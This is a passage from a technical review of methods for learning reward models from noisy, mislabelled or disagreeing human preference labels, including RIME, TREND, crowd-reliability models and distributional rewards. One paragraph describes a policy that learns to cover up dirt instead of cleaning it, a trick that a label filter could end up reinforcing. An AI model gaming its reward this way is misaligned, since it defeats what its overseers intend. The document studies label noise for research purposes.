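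The correction cannot help when errors depend on content. In the earlier example of long answers with hidden errors, the fitted gap on the affected pairs was −0.63 without the correction, instead of 2. Correcting with the true average flip rate of 7% moved it to −0.74, slightly further from the true value.

### Keeping, dropping and flipping labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assesses each label separately. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label to which the reward model assigns a very low probability early in training is more likely than others to be wrong. RIME builds on PEBBLE, adding a filter and a different way of initialising the reward model.

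The filter uses the loss on each comparison, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. If no correct label has a loss above $\rho$, the model gives the right choice a probability of at least $\exp(-\rho)$ and the wrong one at most $1-\exp(-\rho)$. A flipped label therefore has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-\exp(-\rho))$, which is roughly $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ when $\rho$ is small. If $\rho$ is 0.3, correct labels have losses of at most 0.3 and flipped labels have losses of at least 1.35.

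In practice, RIME keeps a label if its loss is below

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the comparisons used in the previous update, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The factor $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term, which contains $\beta_t$, allows for new behaviour, because correct labels also produce high losses when the policy reaches unfamiliar situations. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 2.85 to 1.85. The filter would at first keep any label to which the reward model gives a probability of at least 6%, and later only those above 16%.

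RIME's second threshold is a loss of $3\ln 10$, about 6.9. When a label's loss is above this, the reward model assigns the recorded choice a probability below 0.001, so RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. It leaves out labels with losses between the two thresholds.

The argument for the lower threshold requires $\rho$ to be below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so that losses on correct and flipped labels cannot overlap. This means that the reward model must already favour the right segment in every correctly labelled pair. Early in training, the model is far from meeting this condition, and if the filter makes mistakes then, the model trains on them and the mistakes accumulate.

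This is one reason for RIME's warm start. In PEBBLE's first, exploratory period, the agent earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states. PEBBLE then switches to a new reward model and resets the value network, which estimates future reward, and the policy quickly loses much of what it had learned. Noisy labels make this worse. RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward during the first period, so the policy, the value network and the reward model can carry over. Cheng and colleagues argue that this also gives the filter a better starting point than random weights. The smoother transition seems the more convincing of the two explanations, because the exploration reward contains no information about what the rater wants.

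The tests of RIME used scripted raters and covered three walking or running robots and three robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting and five rates of flipped labels, up to 30%. Averaged over those rates, robots trained with RIME pressed a button successfully 86% of the time, against 50% with PEBBLE. The average return on Quadruped was 416 with RIME and 209 with PEBBLE. On the running robot Cheetah, RIME did no better than PEBBLE (602 against 605).

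The parts of RIME depend on each other. On Walker, with 30% of labels flipped and 1,000 comparisons, the warm start alone raised PEBBLE's return from 431 to 483, the two thresholds alone raised it to 457, and the full method raised it to 741. On Button Press, with 20,000 comparisons, most of the gain came from the thresholds, which alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%. Adding the warm start brought it to 80%. RIME still needs more labels when more of them are wrong. With 500 comparisons on Walker, its return fell from 909 at a 10% flip rate to 493 at 30%, and doubling the comparisons at the 30% rate recovered about 60% of the difference.

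Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human raters. Five students with no background in robotics labelled 100 pairs of clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, knowing only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward that experts had written for the task. RIME nevertheless trained Hopper to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

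The backflip result does not show that RIME can learn from 100 labels when 40% of them are flipped at random. Uniform flips at that rate multiply the number of labels needed by about 25, and RIME struggled on Walker with five times as many labels and a lower error rate. The students' disagreements were probably mostly over pairs that hardly differed, or reflected a view of backflips that the experts' reward left out.

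### Reward models that select for one another

A reward model that picks its own training labels may reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by training three reward models, which start from different random weights and see the comparisons in different orders. In every batch, each model picks the 60% of comparisons on which its loss is lowest. The second model trains on the first one's selection, the third on the second's, and the first on the third's. The method adapts co-teaching, a two-network technique from image classification.

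TREND also gives the agent one to three demonstrations of the task. The policy first learns to imitate them. During later training, they initially make up half of each batch, and this share then falls to a quarter.

With uniform noise flipping 40% of the labels, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks. On Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels between the three models brought success to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration avoided total failure but did not do well, so the selection of labels matters too. On the Hammer task, training each model on its own selection instead of another's gave worse results, though still better than with no selection.

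Huang and colleagues report that about 80% of the labels that TREND used on Hammer were correct when 40% of all labels were wrong. If it kept 60 of every 100 labels, it kept about 48 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, and discarded about 12 of the 60 correct labels. The share it keeps matters somewhat, since performance dropped when it was too high or too low, and they recommend matching it to the estimated share of correct labels. Their setting of 60% exactly matches the 40% flip rate, which nobody would know in advance with real raters.

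### Reducing the influence of each label

A learner can also keep every comparison but limit how much each one affects the reward model. One way is to replace the ordinary loss with the absolute error $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label. Its gradient with respect to the reward gap has size $p(1-p)$, so labels that the model confidently contradicts have almost no effect. If a label contradicts a predicted gap of 2, the gradient is about 0.10, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary loss. For a gap of 6, it is about 0.002, compared with nearly 1. Cheng and colleagues tried this loss in PEBBLE with 30% of labels flipped. Success on Button Press rose from 22% to 71%, but Walker's return rose only from 431 to 453.

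Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, take a middle course with a method called R³M. They treat wrong labels as rare outliers and give each comparison its own adjustment, along with a penalty that keeps most adjustments at zero. For the Bradley-Terry model this can be written as

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\; -\sum_i \ln\sigma(\Delta_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

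where $\Delta_i$ is the predicted reward gap in favour of the recorded choice and $\delta_i$ is the adjustment. An algorithm alternates between improving the reward model and improving the adjustments, at little extra cost in computing.

With the reward model held fixed, the best $\delta_i$ is zero as long as the model gives the recorded choice a probability of at least $1-\lambda$, and the comparison counts as usual. Below that, the adjustment raises the probability to $1-\lambda$, and the gradient stays at $\lambda$ however strongly the reward model disagrees with the label. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 2 has a gradient of 0.6 instead of 0.88. A single badly wrong label therefore does less damage, but many labels that are wrong in the same way can still move the reward model, because the assumption that errors are rare no longer holds.

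Another approach weakens the effect of wrong labels by mixing them with others. Mixup, also from image classification, trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and their labels. *Mixing Corrupted Preferences* (MCP; Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies this to preference learning. If a comparison wrongly labelled 1 makes up 70% of a mixture and a comparison correctly labelled 0 makes up the rest, the target is 0.7 instead of 1, so the error has less effect on training. Averaging reduces isolated errors, but an error that many comparisons share remains.

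In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA), Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) put all the segments that raters preferred in one set and all the others in a second set, instead of keeping them in pairs. A neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers. The program splits each set at random into two halves, and a second network summarises each half as a single list. Training makes summaries from the same set more similar and summaries from different sets less similar. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the whole preferred set. A segment that was put in the preferred set by mistake has little in common with the rest, so it should hardly affect the summary.

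Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on six sets of fixed recordings with human labels. They flipped some of the labels at random and ran each setting eight times. On one set of Hopper robot recordings, SARA's score stayed between 83 and 85 as they raised the share of extra flips from 0 to 20%, and fell to 66 at 40%. A Bradley-Terry reward model of similar design scored 74 with no extra flips, 86 at 10%, 50 at 20% and 59 at 40%. Across all 24 combinations of task and flip rate, SARA scored 5.5 points higher than this model on average, and beat it in 16.

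Other methods sometimes outscored SARA. With no extra flips, a method without a reward model scored 108 on another set of Hopper recordings, where SARA scored 80. That method's score fell to 29 at a 20% flip rate but rose to 55 at 40%, which suggests that luck plays a large part in individual results. An agent trained on the reference reward scored only 81 on the same recordings, so returns on them are a poor measure of the learned reward. SARA's rewards correlated more closely with the reference reward than those of two Bradley-Terry models in all 24 combinations, which is better evidence for SARA, although on some tasks the correlation was close to zero.

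Breaking up the pairs has a drawback that these experiments may not reveal. A mediocre segment counts as preferred if it was paired with a terrible one, and a good segment counts as non-preferred if it was paired with an excellent one. This should average out when a program pairs segments at random, but it could cause SARA to make errors when some kinds of segment are regularly paired with better segments than others are.

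### Testing the filter on errors that depend on content

All but a few of these experiments flip labels uniformly, and the others use human labels or another kind of rater. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) examine how RIME performs when the flips aren't uniform. They define a noise function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, the probability that the label on a pair of segments flips. This probability is constant under uniform noise but varies with what the segments contain under feature-dependent noise.

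The experiments follow RIME's set-up. They use three simulated robots (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped), scripted raters, flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and five runs per setting. The table gives RIME's average return at the lowest and highest flip rates.

| Noise | Pairs whose labels tend to flip | Walker, 10% / 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% / 40% | Quadruped, 10% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All equally | 848 / 120 | 652 / 309 | 575 / 102 |
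| Distance | Segments with similar states and actions | 777 / 360 | 585 / 270 | 443 / 89 |
| VAE | Segments that look similar after a neural network has compressed them | 884 / 94 | 601 / 212 | 402 / 130 |
| Magnitude | Segments with very different joint torques | 905 / 271 | 642 / 114 | 568 / 107 |
| Margin | Segments to which the current reward model gives nearly equal totals | 918 / 113 | 550 / 2 | 460 / 120 |
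| Distance hybrid | A blend of distance and margin | 762 / 170 | 562 / 0 | 326 / 91 |
| VAE hybrid | A blend of VAE and margin | 829 / 84 | 569 / 251 | 523 / 120 |
| Magnitude hybrid | A blend of magnitude and margin | 728 / 90 | 522 / 79 | 478 / 58 |
| Adversarial | Pairs on which the wrong label looks most plausible to the reward model | 898 / 217 | 565 / 26 | 508 / 79 |

The most striking result is on HalfCheetah at a flip rate of 40%, where RIME's return was 309 under uniform noise but practically zero under distance-hybrid noise. PEBBLE and RUNE, which have no filter, still reached 280 and 240 under the same distance-hybrid noise. The labels evidently still contained enough information to learn from, and the filter seems to have lowered RIME's return.

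Elsewhere the results are mixed. RIME's average return was lower with feature-dependent noise than with uniform noise in 30 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker. On Walker, magnitude noise was easier than uniform noise at every flip rate. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because RIME can learn to recognise errors that always come with large torques. Distance noise was often mild as well, because similar segments usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm to the reward model. Li and colleagues also found that vision-language models used as raters on CartPole mostly made mistakes on nearly identical images. On the Hammer task, however, distance noise at 10% cut RIME's return from 4,058 to 1,378.

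The runs also varied widely. On Quadruped at 10%, the return was 575 under uniform noise (standard deviation 270) and 326 under distance-hybrid noise (standard deviation 179). With five runs each, chance could explain this difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the HalfCheetah result at 40%, where the uniform runs had a standard deviation of 102 and the distance-hybrid runs were all close to zero.

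Li and colleagues then compared RIME with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, none of which has a filter. They state that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The average returns in their tables give lower figures. At least one other method had a higher average than RIME in 26 of 32 cases (81%) on HalfCheetah, 16 (50%) on Walker and 9 (28%) on Quadruped. These counts include uniform noise, under which RIME was also not the best on HalfCheetah at flip rates of 10% and 20%. Cheng and colleagues had found no advantage on Cheetah either, so part of RIME's weakness there comes from the task rather than the kind of noise. On Quadruped, RIME's lead at low flip rates was often large.

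Some of the noise is also harsher than a rater would produce. Margin noise reverses every label on the closest pairs, whereas a rater who couldn't tell two segments apart would be right about half the time. Li and colleagues tried several blends of magnitude-hybrid noise for each task and flip rate and kept the one they considered best, so this noise is more of a stress test than a typical case. They did not test TREND because its code was not available.

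### Why the filter can go wrong

A filter of this kind assumes that wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones. This assumption fails on close pairs. If the reward model gives each segment a 50% chance of winning, both possible labels have a loss of 0.69, so no threshold on the loss can tell them apart. Errors under margin noise fall on these pairs. RIME, TREND and PEBBLE also choose new pairs on which their reward models disagree, so the filter may be unable to separate wrong labels from correct ones in much of the data.

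Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the reward model learns the pattern. In the example with hidden errors in long answers, 65% of labels on the affected pairs favour the worse answer, so the fitted reward model favours it too. Its loss is then 0.43 on a wrong label and 1.05 on a correct one, and a filter that removes high-loss labels would remove correct ones first. If it removed half of the correct labels, the share of wrong labels on those pairs would rise from 65% to 79%, and the fitted gap would move from −0.63 to −1.31. Exchanging labels between three reward models offers little protection, because their different starting weights only help with mistakes they don't share, and all three would learn this pattern from the same data.

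Correct labels also contradict a reward model's predictions when the model still has something to learn. If the policy learns a trick, such as covering up dirt instead of cleaning it, the first labels against the trick will contradict a confident prediction. RIME's tolerance for unfamiliar behaviour gives these labels some protection, but it shrinks during training, and a policy may take a long time to find a trick. In the worst case, the disagreement exceeds RIME's upper threshold, and RIME flips the correct label and trains the reward model to prefer the trick.

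Adversarial noise should exploit this weakness as well as any noise can, and it did considerable damage on the robot-arm tasks and HalfCheetah. On Walker, however, RIME did better under adversarial noise than under uniform noise at every flip rate. The most plausible wrong labels may often be on close pairs, where mistakes matter least. Whether a filter helps therefore depends on how much harm the errors it misses would do, which varies by task.

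More reliable gains come from information that the reward model didn't supply, such as TREND's demonstrations. In experiments on Walker, Li and colleagues gave the learner the information that raters tended to confuse similar segments, so it could ignore the most similar pairs. When it was also given the flip rate, it consistently beat ordinary RIME. Without the flip rate, keeping only the least suspicious half of the comparisons still helped at flip rates of 30 and 40%. They concede that knowing the kind of error in advance is a strict assumption. Having a second rater label the same pair avoids that assumption, but it only exposes errors that the two raters don't share.

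## Combining raters who differ in reliability or in values

The methods above treat all labels as if one rater had given them. But many people usually supply the labels, and a record of who gave each one is useful evidence. A rater who has contradicted everyone else on fifty easy pairs will probably do so on the next one. The record can also show that some raters want something different from the rest, in which case their labels may not need correcting.

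### Estimating scores and reliability together

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, ranked a fixed set of items, such as documents, using cheap online comparisons from raters of unknown quality. Their method, Crowd-BT, estimates a score $s_i$ for each item and a reliability $\eta_k$ for each rater:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i).$$

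This is the earlier formula for random flips, with a separate flip probability of $1-\eta_k$ for each rater. A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0.5, the probability is one half regardless of the scores, so the rater's labels don't affect the ranking. At 0, each label is reversed, which makes the labels useful even if the rater misread the instructions and always picks the worse item.

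Crowd-BT alternates between fitting the items' scores and fitting the raters' reliabilities, holding the other fixed each time. Suppose the current scores differ by 3 within each of 100 pairs, so a fully reliable rater would pick the higher-scoring item 95% of the time. A rater who picks the higher-scoring item in 70 of the 100 pairs gets a reliability of about 0.72. When Crowd-BT next fits the scores, this rater's label on a pair with nearly equal scores has 44% of the influence of a fully reliable rater's label.

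Because each estimate depends on the other, poor starting values can lead to a poor solution. Chen and colleagues suggest trusting every rater at first, which makes sense if raters are better than chance on average. Otherwise, one can test the raters on gold pairs, for which an expert has supplied the answer. If no expert is available, they suggest using pairs that more than ten raters have labelled and on which at least 90% of them agree. Testing raters on these pairs measures their agreement with the majority, which reflects their accuracy only if the majority is right.

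Another way to describe reliability is to multiply the score gap by a coefficient for each rater. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\beta_k (s_i - s_j)\big),$$

with $\beta_k$ between −1 and 1. The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliable rater. In Crowd-BT, a rater with a reliability of 0.8 picks the worse item about 20% of the time even when the gap is 6. A rater with $\beta_k = 0.5$ picks it 27% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 5% of the time when the gap is 6. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who click on the wrong item, and the coefficient suits people who have trouble telling similar items apart. The coefficient does the same job as the attention term in Xing's equation, except that it stays the same for all of a rater's pairs and can be negative.

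Shejole and colleagues object that Crowd-BT needs gold pairs to start, although its inventors offer them only as a fallback. Shejole and colleagues' fitting procedure never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but they don't prove that it finds the best overall solution.

### A trust value that can be negative

Crowd-BT ranks a fixed list, whereas a reinforcement learning agent keeps producing new segments. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, therefore combine rater coefficients with a neural reward model inside PEBBLE. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, sets the probability that rater $k$ prefers segment 1 to

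$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R),$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference in total reward between the segments and $\alpha_k$ is the rater's trust value. With positive trust, a label for segment 1 raises that segment's reward relative to the other. With zero trust it has no effect, and with negative trust it lowers the reward.

Training adjusts the reward model and the trust values at the same time. For one comparison, the derivative of the loss with respect to trust is

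$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = \big[\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose segment 1 and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves trust in the opposite direction to this derivative. Suppose trust is 0 and the reward model puts segment 1 ahead by 2. If the rater chose segment 1, the derivative is $(0.5-1)\times 2 = -1$, so trust rises. If the rater chose segment 2, it is $+1$, so trust falls. For a rater who answers at random, these changes cancel on average. If random answers have nevertheless pushed trust up to 0.5, the derivative is −0.54 for one answer and +1.46 for the other. The average is positive, so trust tends to fall back towards zero.

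A rater who never errs would keep gaining trust, so TriTrust-PBRL squeezes trust values into the range from −1 to 1 and divides them by the largest absolute value. It also gives low-trust raters less weight when it updates the reward model. With this weighting, a rater with a trust of 0.3 has about 9% of the influence of a fully trusted one on a close pair, instead of 30%.

### Reversing every sign leaves the predictions unchanged

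The likelihood depends on trust and reward only through their product, so flipping the sign of every trust value and every reward gap leaves the predictions unchanged. The model therefore fits the labels equally well whether three raters are right and one is always wrong, or one is right and three are always wrong. Choosing the wrong solution trains the agent to do the reverse of the task.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that only this sign and a harmless constant added to all rewards remain ambiguous if two conditions hold. The comparisons must connect all the segments, directly or through other segments, and the raters must be connected through shared pairs whose segments differ in reward. Without shared pairs, one rater might compare only A with B and another only B with C. The learner could then double its trust in the second rater and halve the reward gap between B and C without changing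 any prediction. Reversing the signs of both would also change no prediction, so the learner could order A and B correctly but B and C incorrectly.

Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two orientations by starting with zero reward for every segment and equal trust in every rater. The first update then works like an ordinary vote, so the reward moves in the direction that most of the informative raters favour, and later updates reinforce that direction. If the reward model instead starts with large random values, it already ranks some segments above others, and the trust values adjust to fit that ranking.

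The test used simulated raters, a known reference reward and no agent. Adversarial raters preferred the worse segment as reliably as good raters preferred the better one. A run counted as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the reference reward was above 0.5. The table shows the share of correct runs out of 200, each with its own random seed.

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Large random rewards at the start |
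|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The 0% result mirrors the 100% result because one reliable and three adversarial raters give the same labels as three reliable and one adversarial rater would if the goal were reversed. No method that uses only labels and rater identities can get both cases right. The 18% result is harder to explain, since a random starting direction should be right about half the time.

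The rule also held for larger groups. With ten raters in every possible mixture of reliable, random and adversarial, the reward came out the right way round in about 99% of runs whenever reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When their numbers were equal, the share of correct runs was close to chance. The starting rewards don't have to be exactly zero. In the main mixtures with more reliable than adversarial raters, at least 92% of runs were correct when the typical starting gap was no more than 0.5, roughly the gap an ordinary network would produce.

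### What agents gained from knowing the rater

Hosseini and colleagues then trained agents on four simulated robot tasks. In the main tests, three of the four raters were reliable and one was adversarial or random, with ten runs per setting. All the raters were simulated, and each labelled a separate set of pairs, so the proof doesn't cover these experiments because it requires shared pairs. The raters' data are connected only because a single network scores all the segments.

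With an adversarial fourth rater, the agent trained with TriTrust-PBRL swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the reference reward. RIME succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On the running robot Cheetah, TriTrust-PBRL's return was about 800, while RIME, the next best, reached at most 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth rater answered at random instead.

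The flip algebra explains this pattern. If raters receive pairs at random and the learner ignores their identities, one adversarial rater in four has the same effect as uniform noise with a flip rate of 25%. On close pairs, this quadruples the number of labels needed. A learner that identifies the adversarial rater can reverse that rater's labels and lose no information. If the fourth rater instead answers at random, the overall flip rate is 12.5%. Ignoring identities then multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1.8, while discarding the random rater's labels multiplies it by about 1.3.

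For the same reason, an adversarial rater can be more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons on Walker and a crowd of two reliable and three random raters, the average return was 263. Replacing one random rater with an adversarial one raised it to 533. The average gain across four such replacements was 98, and it had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. These averages come from only five runs each.

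RIME and MCP don't use rater identities, so comparing TriTrust-PBRL with them mainly shows how valuable those identities are. A closer comparison is with a version that uses Crowd-BT's formula and the same reward network. On Walker, with two reliable raters, two random and one adversarial, that version's return levelled off at about 850 and fell to about 700 late in training, while TriTrust-PBRL's levelled off at about 950. Both formulas can represent these three kinds of rater exactly, so the difference probably comes from how easily each one trains.

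Real raters are unlikely to be wrong this consistently. In the tests without an agent, a rater who reversed half the labels ended up with trust near zero, and one who reversed a quarter ended up with slightly positive trust. These results are sensible, but they mean the large gains depend on a rater being wrong nearly all the time. A single trust value also can't describe a rater who judges speed well and safety badly.

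Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, learn rewards from many raters' preferences without using the raters' identities. Their reward model compresses each observation and action into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, then computes the reward from a sample of that distribution. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a fixed one, which limits how far contradictory labels can move the rewards. The method also combines several reward models, giving more weight to those whose distributions have moved further from the fixed one, which Xue and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence.

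In their experiments, 100 scripted raters, each with a random mixture of flaws from *B-Pref*, answered PEBBLE's queries. With these raters, PEBBLE's return on Walker was about half of what it achieved with an infallible rater. The new method almost closed this gap. On Cheetah, strengthening the penalty from 1 to 100 raised the return from around 200 to nearly 600. All 100 raters judged by the same reference reward, so the "diverse" preferences in the title differ only in the mistakes raters make.

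### When raters want different things

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for their studies. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

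The reward model in this example receives the question and the answer but not the user's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call income a hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. Other examples are the rater's identity and the criterion the rater was told to use.

They prove that with unlimited comparisons of pairs chosen uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count. This is an option's average chance of beating the others:

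$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal A} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, with ties counting as half. The Borda count is also an old voting rule, and it can give voters a reason to misreport their preferences.

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. On average, B is worth 4 and A only 0.6. If each rater always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted reward puts A ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If B were worth only 1 to the minority, A would have the higher average, but the labels would be the same, so no method could learn the right ranking from them in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version of this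 result.

Raters' hesitation could reveal something about how strong their preferences are. If each rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula instead, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time and the minority almost never would. A would then win 44% of comparisons, and B would come out ahead. But a strong preference can never count for more than one full vote. If A were worth 2 to the majority, it would win 53% of comparisons, even though B would still be worth more than three times as much on average.

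The other answers in the data also affect the result. In the earlier example, raters always pick their favourite. If the developers add an answer C, the majority might rank the three answers A, B, C and the minority might rank them B, C, A. A would then get 60% of the votes against both B and C, while B would get 40% against A and 100% against C. B's average would be 70% and A's 60%, so the fitted reward would now be higher for B, even though no rater had changed their mind about A and B.

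It isn't obvious that a reward model should maximise average value instead, since Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when differences between raters have the same distribution around every option. This condition is more plausible when raters misjudge at random than when they belong to organised groups with different needs.

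### Four ways to keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to learn a distribution of values for each answer instead of one score. In the simpler version, answer $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$, and the probability that it beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread means that people value the answer very differently, and it doesn't shrink to zero as more data arrive. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible values.

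They tested both versions on a public data set in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion used for each pair. In the simpler version, the answer itself explained 53% of the variation in value on the mixed data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the model lacked information that affected the ratings.

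The next test used prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The second distributional version did so for 32% when it ranked answers by their average value, but for 13% when it ranked them by the 1st percentile of their distributions. With the 1st-percentile ranking, its agreement with raters on helpfulness was only two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

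Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution for each answer or state doesn't record who wanted what. Suppose states A and B are each worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, while C is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. All three states then have the same distribution, half ones and half zeros. But a robot that visits A and B gives all the value to group 1, while one that visits B and C gives both groups the same amount. This problem matters more for an agent that makes a series of decisions than for a chatbot that produces a single answer.

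Learning a separate reward for each group avoids this problem. In the data set above, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 4% of the trick prompts, and one trained only on helpfulness labels did so for 52%. Developers could combine the two in whatever proportion they chose. However, this requires a record of which group each label came from, and each reward model has less data to learn from. People in the same income bracket may also agree about grants but disagree about everything else. And separate rewards don't settle what to do when the same decision applies to everyone, as with a robot in a shared kitchen.

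Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues try to find the groups' rewards without knowing who belongs to which group. Their method, POPL, treats each comparison as a separate goal and looks for candidate rewards or policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative satisfies all the same comparisons and at least one more. The program starts with random candidates and shuffles the comparisons. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then those that also agree with the second, and so on until one is left. If no remaining candidate agrees with a comparison, the program skips it. Earlier comparisons get priority, so repeating this with new shuffles favours different groups. The program then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the selection.

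In a grid world where one group wanted the agent to use the top door and the other the bottom door, POPL found policies for both groups, while a competing method found a policy for only one. In the chatbot test, POPL scored the harmful answer higher for 18% of the trick prompts when it averaged over the whole set of rewards, and for 15% when it used the 10th percentile. Picking a reward for a particular group requires a few comparisons from that group. In one simple experiment, the number required was 2% of the number in the training data.

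POPL's main weakness is its sensitivity to wrong labels. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal, but their proof assumes that no labels are wrong. If a rater mislabels a comparison, a reward that agrees with that label and all of the group's other labels will rank above the group's true reward. POPL's set may then contain rewards that represent nobody's wishes. POPL also searches by random changes instead of following gradients, which they list as a limitation.

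A set of rewards does not determine which behaviour to choose. One rule is to maximise the lowest value that any group receives, which protects the worst-off group. In the example with A and B, suppose the chatbot can give A some of the time and B the rest. If it gives A with probability $p$, the majority gets $p$ on average and the minority gets $10(1-p)$. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at $p = 10/11$, so the chatbot gives A 91% of the time. The minority values B so much that getting it only 9% of the time gives them the same average value as the majority.

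Most people probably wouldn't expect that outcome from a rule meant to protect the worst-off. The outcome also depends on numbers that comparisons don't provide. If B is worth 1 instead of 10 to the minority, the chatbot would give A and B equally often, although every rater votes as before. Adding 5 to all the minority's values would make the majority worse off in every case, so the chatbot would always give A. Bradley-Terry comparisons can't determine the zero point of a reward, so protecting the worst-off requires a separate judgement about how to compare one group's rewards with another's. The rule also gives great influence to any small group, including one that is mistaken.

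### Telling a mistaken minority from a dissenting one

TriTrust-PBRL could treat a divided population as unanimous. Suppose the same 60% of raters disagreed with the other 40% on every pair. The majority would set the direction of the reward, and the trust scores for the minority would become negative, so a minority vote for B would count as a vote for A. If the minority disagreed about only one topic, those scores would stay positive, and its votes on that topic would look like noise. POPL has the opposite problem, because it could learn a separate reward for raters who share a misunderstanding.

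The experiments don't show which treatment of disagreement is right, because each one fixed in advance what the disagreement meant. TriTrust-PBRL's adversarial raters were designed to be wrong, and both of POPL's groups in the grid world had legitimate preferences. With real raters, someone would have to find out whether a disagreement reflects wrong answers or different values.

Anonymous labels can't distinguish disagreement between raters from rater error. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, 40% of them may prefer B, or everyone may prefer A and click on the wrong answer 40% of the time. Asking the same people about the same pair again would separate these cases. Raters who consistently prefer B would repeat their answer every time, while raters with a 40% error rate would do so only 52% of the time. This requires tracking raters across sessions and having them relabel at least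 some pairs. If different raters also label the same pairs, researchers can check whether the same people agree with each other from pair to pair.

However, people can also repeat the same mistake, as they probably would with a hidden error in a fluent answer. Researchers could better distinguish mistaken raters from dissenting ones with evidence that changes only the mistaken raters' answers. For example, they could point out the error and ask again. A rater who switches was probably mistaken, while one who understands the error but still prefers the answer probably values something else more. This test could mislead, since some raters may switch just to please the researcher.

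Gold pairs about facts could provide a second check. A rater who gets these right but disagrees with the majority elsewhere is more likely to be dissenting than careless. But gold pairs can't be used for questions of value, because choosing the "right" answer would mean taking a side. It is also unclear how many repeated labels such tests would need when raters differ in both skill and values, or whether developers would pay for repeated labels instead of labelling new pairs.

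## Deliberately false labels

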